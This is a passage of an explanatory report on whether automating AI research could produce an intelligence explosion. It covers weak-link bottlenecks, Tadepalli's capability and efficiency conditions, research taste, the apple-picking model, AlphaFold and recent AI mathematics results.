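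Better chips also take time to have an effect. Suppose factories normally double the world's stock of AI compute in a year, and a new design makes each chip twice as powerful. A year after the factories switch to the new design, total computing power would be only 1.5 times what it would have been otherwise, because half the chips in use would still be old. A company can start using a better algorithm on all its chips much sooner.

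In the full-stack case, twice as many robots could build twice as many factories and robots in the same time. Even a small improvement in robot technology would then be enough for acceleration, unless raw materials became much harder to obtain. This loop also adds compute directly, so it is the least vulnerable to a shortage of experiments. But it requires robots that can do all the physical work of mining, construction and manufacturing, and Forethought expects AI to take over this work last.

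Even if the software loop is too weak by itself, Forethought considers a gradual full-stack explosion fairly plausible. Progress would start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 because of the long delays, then speed up until effective compute doubled within months or less.

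## What happens if some research tasks still need people?

Most of the calculations so far assume that a company's AI systems can do every research task. Until they can, people must do some of the work, and the rest may have to wait for them. By Amdahl's law, if AI systems can do 90 hours of a 100-hour project almost instantly, the ten hours that need people limit the speed-up to tenfold.

Economists call such tasks complements, or "weak links", because more output from one cannot make up for too little from another. In statistics, for example, Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

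### Why the limit can be higher than tenfold

The tenfold limit assumes that every project needs all ten of its human hours. If researchers can partly make up for scarce human work with more of everything else, the limit is higher. How much higher depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. Suppose people used to do all the tasks, AI now does a share α of them with unlimited output, and all the researchers move to the tasks that remain. The largest possible increase in research effort is then:

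maximum increase = 1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 2.7-fold | 4-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 27-fold | 100-fold | 370-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 720-fold | 10,000-fold | 134,000-fold |

A σ of 0 gives the tenfold limit from the example. At a σ of 0.5, automating 90% of tasks allows at most a hundredfold increase. Ten times as many people work on each remaining task, and the abundance of everything else makes their work ten times as productive. At a σ of 1 or more, there is no limit.

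A company could therefore gain a lot even if the last tenth of the work always needed people. With a duplication penalty (λ) of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in research effort would make progress ten times as fast at first. But the pace would fall as ideas became harder to find, unless AI kept taking over more tasks.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2019 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, machines gradually take over more tasks but never get better at the tasks they already do. Bottlenecks can hold growth back, but growth can explode if AI takes over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

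In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) add machines that keep improving and compare the model with US history. They find that automation helps mainly because it moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, US productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023.

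They use a σ of 0.3, partly because the share of US business income that pays for computing fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even as computing became cheaper. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share of their income on it as its price fell.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. If automation continues as it has across US business, economic growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

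If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. But in the slower simulation, this limit makes no visible difference for 75 years. For decades, the speed of automation matters much more than whether machines can ever do the last 3% of tasks.

That speed is the weakest part of the data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when businesses automated them, which they call a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across US business. If the true rate of automation were half of what ChatGPT reported, that gap would fall to 0.1 percentage points.

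The simulations also assume that AI will take over tasks about as fast as earlier machines did, either across the economy or in the computer industry. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will come sooner, and predicts economic growth of at least 30% by 2040. AI research could also move faster than the economy as a whole, because AI can take over most of it without learning to do jobs such as wiring houses or caring for patients.

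### How broad does AI's ability have to be?

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the weak-link argument to individual research fields. His model asks how much progress a fixed research budget can buy. The answer depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how good they are at those tasks, and how strongly the tasks complement each other. In his main examples, σ is 0.5, and machines start with half of the tasks and a third of the budget. Progress would then speed up as follows:

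| Change | Increase in the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do | 2.25-fold |
| The same, but only for half of those tasks | 1.44-fold |
| Machines take over all human tasks but get no better | 2.25-fold |
| Machines become infinitely good and take over 25% of human tasks | 4-fold |
| Machines become infinitely good and take over 90% of human tasks | 225-fold |

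The second row accounts for equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, which smarter AI does not directly improve. The last row combines the hundredfold gain from automating 90% of human work with the 2.25-fold gain in the first row.

Benjamin Jones concludes that even millions of AI geniuses would not make a field progress ten times as fast unless they took over at least roughly half of the tasks that people now do. If machines took over 60% of those tasks, they would also have to become about 100 times as productive as today's machines. If they took over 80%, a tenfold improvement would be enough.

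These are only the initial gains. In fields where further proportional progress gets harder, the long-run effect is smaller.

The evidence for the value of σ is indirect. Benjamin Jones cites his own earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which implies a σ of about 0.5 for the median field. But that study measured how the contributions of different people combine, not how human work combines with that of machines. He also points out that inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, while his computer needs a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence that σ is below 1, since otherwise such a gain on one task should have transformed the field. It is much weaker evidence on whether σ is 0.3 or 0.6, a difference that matters a lot once AI can do most of the work, as the table of limits shows.

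Benjamin Jones expects much larger gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the tasks consist of thinking. AI research resembles software design in many ways, but it also depends on experiments.

### Two conditions for an explosion

Benjamin Jones's model takes AI's abilities as given. Tadepalli adds the feedback loop, in which research improves the AI systems that do the research. The model has a fixed number of human researchers, L, and a fixed amount of compute, C, for running AI researchers. The level of AI technology, A, determines two other quantities:

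- **Capability**, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The share that still needs people, 1 − α, shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). If A rises by 1%, this human-only share falls by μ (mu) per cent.
- **Efficiency**, ν (nu), is how much work AI gets out of each unit of compute on the tasks it can do. It grows in proportion to A^η. If A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η (eta) per cent.

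The loop has four steps:

1. Multiplying efficiency by compute gives the AI workforce, X = ν · C, counted in human researchers.
2. The company gives the AI workforce the tasks that AI can do and leaves the rest to people. Their combined research effort is R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).
3. Research improves the technology according to the Jones equation, so the growth rate of A is δ · R^λ ÷ A^β. As before, δ is how productive research is, λ is the duplication penalty and β is rising difficulty.
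4. Better technology raises both capability and efficiency, and the loop starts again.

If AI can do so many tasks that its workforce becomes too thinly spread, people return to some of the automated tasks, and R is simply L + X. An invented company with 1,000 human researchers and a σ of 0.5 shows how capability and efficiency work together. The table gives its research effort, measured in human researchers:

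| Share of tasks AI can do | AI workforce of 100,000 | AI workforce of 1 million | AI workforce of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,960 | 3,996 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 55,000 | 93,000 | 99,000 |
| 99% | 101,000 | 926,000 | 5.1 million |

If only efficiency improves, the company moves along a row. When AI can do half of the tasks, making the AI workforce a hundred times larger adds only 1% to research effort, because the 1,000 people doing the other half can't keep up. If only capability improves, the company moves down a column, and the same AI workforce has to cover more and more tasks. In the left-hand column, research effort can never exceed that of 101,000 people, and a fixed amount of effort produces slower and slower progress as ideas become harder to find.

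Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

efficiency: λ · η > β

capability: λ · μ ÷ (1 − σ) > β

When technology improves by 1%, the AI workforce grows by η%, and the limit that human work places on research effort rises by μ/(1 − σ)%. In the long run, research effort grows only as fast as the slower of the two. That growth has to outpace rising difficulty even after the duplication penalty.

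Dividing each left-hand side by β gives the efficiency returns, λη/β, and the capability returns, λμ/((1 − σ)β). Both must be above 1. The efficiency returns are the *r* from the earlier sections, applied to the cost of running AI.

In this model, AI never takes over every research task, but an explosion is still possible as long as the share of research done by people keeps shrinking fast enough.

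### An explosion in 49% of simulations

Tadepalli's estimate of the efficiency returns is the 1.07 reported earlier. The capability returns come from five numbers:

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

- 1.93 is the yearly growth rate of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person needs. Since 2023, the horizon has doubled every 131 days.
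- 0.46 is the share of this growth that comes from better software. The rest comes from more training compute, which stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion.
- 1.31 converts growth in the time horizon into a fall in the human-only share of tasks.
- 0.61 is σ, which Tadepalli takes from an economic model by Epoch AI because nobody has estimated it for AI research.
- 0.86 is the yearly growth rate of staff at leading AI companies.

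Without rounding, the result is 3.45. Both conditions therefore hold, but efficiency only barely. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from plausible ranges:

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress explodes | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

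The 49% is the share of draws from ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. Tadepalli warns that it "is not the probability" of a software intelligence explosion. The data are also too noisy for a precise probability, and they describe past AI development.

Tadepalli is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws, and efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

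The model may underestimate what AI could do. If AI became much better than any person at choosing research directions, this would appear in the model only as higher efficiency on that task. The model therefore leaves out an intelligence explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

### From time horizons to a share of research

The capability estimate depends on converting METR's time horizon into a share of research tasks, which requires several strong assumptions. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer tasks. Tadepalli also assumes that, above four hours, the share of work in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−*k*). With a *k* of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people.

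That value of *k* comes from only 15 tasks in METR's test suite. Including all 27 tasks longer than one hour lowers it to 0.52. Suppose AI could do half of all research work today and its time horizon kept growing at the recent rate, helped by more training compute. A year later, it could do 96% of the work if *k* is 1.31, but only 82% if *k* is 0.52.

The higher value is probably too high, because the data contain few long tasks. METR's suite has 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, but only five of them have a time measured from a person's successful attempt. The longest measured time is 18.5 hours, while a real research project can take months. Leaving out long tasks makes them look rarer than they are, which raises *k* and makes automation look faster.

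METR designed the suite's tasks to test AI systems, not to be a sample of AI research, so they have clear goals, need little outside context and mostly allow automatic scoring. Length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. An experienced researcher may need only a minute to see that an experiment is pointless, and AI could still be bad at such judgements when it can complete week-long coding tasks. If short tasks like this still need people, a longer time horizon will not remove the bottleneck.

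How much these problems matter depends on σ. With research input growing at 0.86 a year, one can work out how fast software progress must shrink the human-only share for the capability condition to hold:

| σ | Necessary fall in the human-only share per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.61 | 28% |

Tadepalli's figures imply a fall of 69% a year from software alone, which is enough in every row. With a *k* of 0.52, the fall is only 37%. That would still be enough at a σ of 0.5 or 0.61, but not at the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. So the conclusion that capability is improving fast enough is less secure than it seems from a return of 3.45.

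Cunningham and colleagues avoid this conversion by estimating directly how much more productive AI research becomes when models improve. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which they admit is also flawed. In their model, each one-point rise in the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to accelerate on its own. Their rough estimate for the period since the launch of coding agents is 9%, although they think the figure has been rising. This is evidence that the loop is not yet strong enough, but the estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers.

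### Can growth explode before automation is complete?

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth can explode even if some research tasks still need people. They model the economy as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips help people develop better algorithms. Higher output also pays for more research. In this model, growth explodes if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of research.

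*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about the paper, reports that AI would have to do only 13% of the tasks in every sector to produce explosive growth. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in the production of final goods, because chip research has had such high returns. In one simulation, automating all of software research and 5% of tasks everywhere else leads to a singularity within six years.

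These figures assume a σ of 1, so they do not rebut the bottleneck argument. With a σ of 1, a larger AI workforce always helps. If AI can do 13% of research tasks, a hundred times as many AI researchers raise research effort 1.8-fold, and another hundredfold increase raises it 1.8-fold again. With a σ of 0.5, automating 13% of tasks could never raise research effort more than about 1.3-fold, however many AI researchers there were. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out bottlenecks, which they consider an important feature of the economics of AI. They add that growth only slightly above the threshold for an explosion could take many decades to become extreme.

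They reply to Jones and Tonetti that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In a weak-link economy, adding AI workers helps less and less while their range of tasks stays the same, but each newly automated task relieves part of the bottleneck. Tadepalli's capability condition expresses the same idea for AI research. Jones and Tonetti's own model also allows an explosion, but a slow one, because machines initially take over only 1.7% to 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. Tadepalli estimates 69% a year for AI research.

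The two sides therefore disagree more about how quickly AI will remove bottlenecks than about whether they exist. One estimate of that speed comes from ChatGPT's account of how American businesses automated their work, and the other from a small set of test tasks. A direct measurement would track how the share of tasks that only people can do changes inside an AI company. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has sorted its R&D into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but he could not use these ratings to estimate capability because the company has published only the totals.

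## Could new methods break past the limits?

Most of the models so far treat a more capable AI researcher as equal to some number of ordinary ones. If no number of ordinary researchers could do the same work, values of *r* measured on growing human workforces may not apply to AI systems that keep getting smarter. Such systems might also find new methods where progress with the old ones has slowed.

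### Better researchers instead of more of them

In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against "the World". More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) uses the game to show how badly people combine their abilities. The World played far better than its best members could have alone, so numbers helped, but not enough to beat one exceptional player. Kasparov was also reading the World's online discussions, as Yudkowsky later acknowledged, and this advantage weakens the example.

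Yudkowsky thinks science has the same problem, and that an extra decade helps a field much more than extra scientists do. He mostly blames human limitations. For example, Kasparov's opponents couldn't copy a strong player's skill, but AI systems could. On this view, adding AI researchers would help more than adding human ones, even if the AIs had only ordinary ability.

Yudkowsky's main argument is that AI systems could redesign their own minds, so he expects their progress to be much faster than the human record suggests. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, but he attributes most of the difference in ability to how they work. Evolution does not seem to have needed ten times as long for each successive improvement. People then invented agriculture, science and computers, but could not use them to redesign their own brains. This evidence is thin because it comes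 from a single line of descent and nobody knows how to convert natural selection into years of engineering. Yudkowsky calls his own comparison "incredibly oversimplified".

Yudkowsky also describes the opposite case, an "intelligence fizzle", in which improvement grows only with the logarithm of the work put into it. A million units of work would then bring 13.8 units of improvement. If the AI added those 13.8 units to its next effort, the result would still be 13.8. AI software has fallen between his two cases, since its efficiency has kept doubling about as often as the number of researchers has.

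One reader raised the same question about Davidson and Houlden's published simulation, which converts gains in capability into extra parallel researchers. The reader objected that, a few months into an explosion, the best AI systems might make advances that no number of human-level researchers could make in the same time. A person who could remember and understand the whole internet might easily come up with ideas that seem out of reach to everyone else. Past data on how quickly ideas ran out would then be of little use in predicting that person's first year of research.

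Davidson agreed that greater intelligence would probably drive most of the progress. He replied that one can measure the effect of a small step in ability and then apply it repeatedly. Suppose that researchers who are one standard deviation better make progress 1.5 times as fast, and that tripling the number of researchers does the same. About 5.7 such steps make progress ten times as fast, which the simulation represents as roughly 500 times as many researchers. This conversion gives the right pace as long as each step in ability keeps multiplying progress by 1.5, even if 500 average researchers could never match one genius in reality.

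Nobody has tested that condition above the human range. Davidson accepted that the steps might become more valuable there, because a system more intelligent than anyone before it has no competitors for the ideas it finds easy. But in his own check, the simulation implied that ten times as much effective training compute makes researchers' progress 4 times as fast, while a calculation from a survey of AI researchers gave only 2.2 times. The simulation may therefore already give too much weight to quality.

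### An explosion driven by research taste

Research taste could matter most when chips are scarce. *TastyBench*, a proposed test of this skill, describes it as a "compute efficiency multiplier".

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts research taste at the centre of its forecast. Better coding speeds up experiments, but it helps less and less once the company is short of chips to run them on. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable. In simplified form, with A for software quality and β for rising difficulty:

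growth rate of A ∝ research taste × number of experiments ÷ A^β

Suppose the number of experiments stays fixed and each doubling of A multiplies taste by 2^m. Then:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(m−β)

Progress accelerates if m is larger than β, that is, if taste improves faster than further progress gets harder. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity" because it needs neither more chips nor better coding. With parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, it happens in 38% of simulations.

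The weak point is the value of m. The model assumes that the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the taste of the median one, which means taste multiplies by about 1.5 with each standard deviation. If the pattern continued, an AI system nine standard deviations above the median would have about 45 times the median researcher's taste. No human researcher is near that level, and a survey that supports the pattern within the human range had only 12 respondents. The model sets an upper limit on taste, but that limit is also a guess.

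Even this model treats better taste as equivalent to more experiments. A researcher with 3.7 times the median taste achieves as much as a median researcher who runs 3.7 times as many experiments. The equation can't represent a discovery that the median researcher would never make, however many experiments they ran.

### Past breakthroughs are already in the averages

The best objection to relying on new methods is that the historical record already includes them. Suppose a field improves by 20% a year through small steps, and once a decade someone finds a new method that triples performance. Over ten years, performance rises about 19-fold, or 34% a year. An estimate of *r* based on that 34% already includes the breakthrough, so anyone who expects further breakthroughs to raise *r* counts them twice.

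Estimates of efficiency gains in language models include the switch to the transformer, which improved efficiency far more than any other single change. The chip industry that Bloom and colleagues studied also changed its manufacturing methods several times, yet it still needed more and more researchers. New methods can become harder to find, just as other ideas can.

One answer is that these averages come from people whose natural abilities hardly changed, whereas AI systems would get better at finding breakthroughs. The difference is real but smaller than it sounds, because human researchers also gained computers, better instruments and more accumulated knowledge. For new methods to change the outcome, AI's ability to find them has to grow faster than the difficulty of finding them. This is the same comparison between m and β, applied to large discoveries, for which there is far less data.

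### Testing the most promising candidates first

Two recent models describe how AI might change the search for ideas. In the first, from *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023), a researcher has a huge list of candidates, such as every molecule that one could build from a given set of parts. With only 30 parts, each either present or absent, there are more than a billion combinations. The researcher predicts how likely each candidate is to work and tests the most likely ones first. The search ends with the first success, or when the next candidate's chance of success is no longer worth the cost of a test.

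To see what better predictions do, suppose each test costs 4% of what a success is worth. Then only candidates with at least a 4% chance of success are worth testing.

| | Poor predictions | Better predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each candidate works | 5% for the first ten, then below 4% | 30%, 20%, 10%, then 2% each |
| Candidates worth testing | 10 | 3 |
| Chance of a success | 40% | 50% |
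| Average number of tests | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| Tests per success | 20 | 4.6 |

The better predictions improve the odds while using less than a third of the tests, so research taste could make up for scarce chips. In March 2026, an agent in Karpathy's autoresearch set-up tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, or about one in 35. That leaves a lot of room for better predictions.

However, the gain is limited because even a perfect prediction needs one test to confirm it. In the example, researchers could never get more than 20 times as many successes from the same number of tests. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that once predictions are good, the capacity to run tests becomes the bottleneck, and that much of the benefit may be lost unless someone invests in more testing capacity.

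It also makes more sense to test candidates in parallel when tests are slow, and one at a time when they are fast. A researcher who tests three candidates at once gets the answer in the time of a single test but always runs all three. Testing them one by one takes 2.3 rounds on average, but the researcher can stop at the first success. An AI company might therefore test changes to a short program one at a time but run several candidates for a large model side by side, even though most of them will fail.

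In this model, the list of candidates is fixed. Better predictions help researchers find the best molecule on the list, but they don't add new kinds of molecules to it. Agrawal and colleagues chose a fixed list because it fits how scientists were using AI at the time. They suggest that a model in which AI combines ideas would suit systems closer to human-like general intelligence.

### Exhausting the ideas within reach

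METR's comparison of AI research to apple-picking has a formal version, *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* by Cunningham and Shetty (2026). People can reach every idea on the tree, while AI agents can reach only a share h of them but find those more cheaply. If X is the spending on agents and Y the spending on people, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which they find ideas, then:

share of ideas left = h · e^(−aX − bY) + (1 − h) · e^(−bY)

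The first term covers the ideas that both can reach, and the second covers those that only people can reach. Suppose agents can reach 40% of the ideas and find them ten times as fast per dollar (*a* = 1, *b* = 0.1):

| Total spending | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone | Found by the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 35% | 18% | 35% |
| 5 | 40% | 39% | 52% |
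| 10 | 40% | 63% | 71% |
| 20 | 40% | 86% | 89% |

The agents are far ahead at first, but people overtake them soon after spending reaches 5 units. The best plan is to spend the first 1.8 units on agents and everything after that on people. A million more copies of the same agent would change nothing, because the ideas within their reach have run out. Each new generation of agents can find ideas that the previous one couldn't, so progress comes in bursts. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother in practice, partly because companies release new models so often.

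In AI research, the ideas that agents find can also extend the next generation's reach. Suppose raising the agents' reach by one centimetre exposes enough new ideas to raise the next generation's by another 1.2 centimetres. The process then continues and speeds up. If each centimetre leads to only 0.8 more, the reach rises by five centimetres in total and stops. The outcome depends on how many ideas lie just beyond the agents' current reach, which can vary across the tree. An accelerating loop could therefore stall at a sparse patch until people find a way across it.

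This is a different kind of limit from a low *r*. In the Jones equation, more effort always brings some progress, but here it can bring none. Cunningham and Shetty call the self-improvement part a "proof of concept" and do not estimate how dense the ideas are. They also assume that human discoveries do not put new ideas within the agents' reach, although they think they do in reality.

The examples offered in support of the model are shallow and deep improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun. An optimiser called Muon, which came from original human research, cut the training time by 21%, and developers later used it for models with up to a trillion parameters. One AI contribution replaced slow loops with faster library calls and saved about 1.2%. But an improvement's size doesn't show how deep it is. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better programs, made an important part of the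 training software for Google's Gemini models 23% faster. Another of the "deep" human improvements adapted a pattern from a 2015 computer-vision model, so it was more a new combination than a new concept.

### Protein structures before and after AlphaFold

The history of protein structure prediction shows how much a new method can change. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. Since 1994, research teams have competed every two years to predict shapes that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. The score runs from 0 to 100, and about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment. The hardest category contains proteins that do not resemble any with a known shape:

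| Contest | Best team's median score in the hardest category |
|---|---|
| 2006 to 2016 | Around 40 or lower |
| 2018 (AlphaFold) | Just under 60 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 87 |

For a decade, many research groups made almost no improvement in this category. DeepMind, a newcomer to the field, then raised the score by more than 40 points in two contests. Its median score across all categories was 92.4 in 2020. Anyone who had extended the trend in research productivity up to 2016 would have greatly underestimated later progress.

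AlphaFold 2 still depended on decades of slow work. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had determined one by one. The model also used advances from elsewhere in AI, including the attention mechanism on which transformers are based. Few slow-moving fields have both a lot of reliable data and an automatic way to score answers. AlphaFold is also a selected example, since the many fields where no new method arrived are less well known.

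Whether productivity rose depends on how broadly one defines the field. It rose enormously in predicting the shapes of single proteins. Researchers then turned to problems AlphaFold 2 had left open, such as how several proteins fit together, how drugs bind to them, and how to design new ones. The 2022 contest put more weight on groups of proteins, and most of the leading teams built on AlphaFold 2. The breakthrough largely finished one line of work and started others, which may eventually slow down too.

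The effect on medicine is harder to see. The US regulator approved 59 new drugs in 2018 and 50 in 2024. Drugs take a decade or more to develop, so AlphaFold could not yet have affected these numbers much. But drug developers need to know more than a protein's shape, and they still have to test each drug on patients. Agrawal and colleagues describe this bottleneck, in which predictions get much better but tests remain as slow as before.

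The case is also a partial test of Yudkowsky's scenario. In 2013, he noted that some of the best work on protein structures came from members of the public playing an online puzzle game, and correctly inferred that better algorithms would bring gains. But he also treated predicting protein structures as a milestone on a self-improving AI's path to superintelligence, with molecular nanotechnology following soon after. A specialised system that did not improve itself solved most of the problem in 2020, and molecular nanotechnology has not followed. His scenario also required an AI that could design working molecular machines, which is much harder than predicting the shape of an existing protein.

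### Hill-climbing and rare ideas

Toby Ord thinks the prospects for an explosion depend largely on what kind of ideas AI research needs. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he distinguishes hill-climbing, which means making small changes to an existing design and keeping those that help, from rare creative ideas that open up a new approach. Connectionism, the idea of building intelligence from networks of simple units, is an example of the second kind. Ord thinks progress could be explosive if hill-climbing is enough. But AI research may also need rare ideas, and he sees no evidence yet that AI systems can supply them. He considers an explosion credible but unlikely.

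In the apple-picking model, hill-climbing alone would cause an explosion only if each round brought enough new improvements within reach for the next one, which is a reason to doubt that it would.

Ord told interviewer Rob Wiblin that mathematics also has several layers. The lowest is calculation, which took up about half of mathematicians' time until machines took it over in the twentieth century. Computer programs have since taken over most routine algebra. Next comes proving theorems. Above that is choosing which questions are interesting, since most of the infinitely many true statements are not worth proving. The highest layer is creating new branches of mathematics. Before Claude Shannon invented information theory, for example, nobody could properly ask how much information a noisy channel can carry. Ord said AI systems had not shown that they could create new branches. When Wiblin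 suggested that they soon would, Ord said they might.

### What AI has done in mathematics

When Ord gave the interview, AI had already disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, as points are added to a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Ord found the disproof impressive because it connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related. He saw it as a new combination of existing ideas that also gave mathematicians new ideas to import from one area to the other.

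AI systems have since solved much larger problems. The researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), reported two of OpenAI's results, a new method for linear programming and a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture followed in December, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also dates from November:

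| Problem | What it asks | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Whether the zeros of a function that governs the prime numbers lie where Riemann expected | Proved, November 2026 |
| Linear programming | Whether a fast method exists whose number of steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have | Method found, November 2026 |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | Whether a short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-dimensional polyhedron | Disproved, November 2026 |
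| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Whether every space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly | Disproved, December 2026 |

Huiberts calls linear programming and the Hirsch conjecture the two big open problems in optimisation. The proof checker Lean has confirmed the Hirsch disproof and the main result on the Poincaré conjecture. These results do not fit the view that AI solves only easy problems. In the spring, Cunningham and Shetty quoted the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI was good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems". By his count, it had helped to solve about fifty of Erdős's problems, with some six hundred left. He compared AI systems to machines that can jump higher than people but cannot mark a partial route up a cliff for others to follow. He also expected more problems to be solved with the next big advance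 in the models. In terms of the apple-picking model, the results since then mean that AI's reach has grown.

It is less clear whether the new results needed new concepts. A program can check a proof quickly, but mathematicians usually take years to decide how original its ideas are, partly by seeing whether they help with other problems. The Poincaré case shows why one cannot tell from the problem alone whether a solution needs new concepts. Topologists had long had candidates for a four-dimensional sphere that is topologically but not smoothly equivalent to the ordinary one, but they had no way to prove that any candidate really was different. Their standard tools for telling smooth four-dimensional spaces apart give no information about spheres. A disproof could come from a new tool or from a new use of an old one. In 2009, Freedman, Gompf and colleagues proposed a route that relied on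 a known way of distinguishing knots. According to GeekRadar, the six papers setting out OpenAI's disproof date from 4 December, so mathematicians have had almost no time to judge how original the ideas are.

Even a new combination of known methods could be enough for a breakthrough in AI research, as AlphaFold 2 and some of the best speedrun records suggest. Solving problems and creating theories also overlap. Évariste Galois helped to found group theory in the nineteenth century while working on an old question about which equations can be solved with a formula. Solving a hard problem also requires choosing many smaller questions along the way, so an AI system that proves a deep theorem has shown some skill at choosing questions, at least when the final goal is fixed.

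But generations of mathematicians had already singled out these problems as important, stated them precisely and worked out which related results would matter. The solutions do not show that an AI system could have picked the Riemann hypothesis from endless possible conjectures. The list also contains only successes, so it does not show how often the same systems failed.

AI research may depend less on choosing problems than mathematics does, because much of it has a stated goal, such as reaching a given level of performance with less compute. The inventors of the transformer, for example, were working on machine translation, which had an established score. But results in AI can be harder to check. A computer can check whether a mathematical proof is right with little computation, while testing a new way of training large models may take months of computing. Some decisive steps in AI also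 depended on the choice of question. Researchers who trained ever larger models to predict text, for instance, were betting that this narrow task would produce general abilities, and a translation score could not have guided that choice.

### Can AI judge which research is worth doing?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton come closer to measuring this kind of judgement. They asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model, first alone, and then to revise their scores after discussing disagreements in pairs. From these scores, they chose 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher clearly and confidently preferred one to the other. AI models then had to predict which proposal the researcher preferred.

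Guessing would be right half the time. Other researchers agreed with the chosen preference in about 77% of pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% when it reasoned at length and 48% when it reasoned little. All the other models, released up to the summer of 2026, scored within the range expected from guessing. Many changed their answers when they saw the same two proposals in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to.

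These results suggest that judgement about research lags well behind the ability to solve stated problems. But expert judgement is an unreliable standard. Before any discussion, and before Baig and colleagues selected the confident answers, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly more than by chance. All the proposals also came from one AI model, so they may differ less than a routine idea and a great one would. And the test measures agreement with today's researchers, so a system with much better taste could get a low score. To find out which preferences were right, someone would have to carry out both proposals in each pair and compare the results.

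## What has AI done to the pace of AI research so far?

Since early 2025, AI systems have taken over much of the daily work at the leading AI companies. The companies have published many figures about this change, but most measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent use. The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

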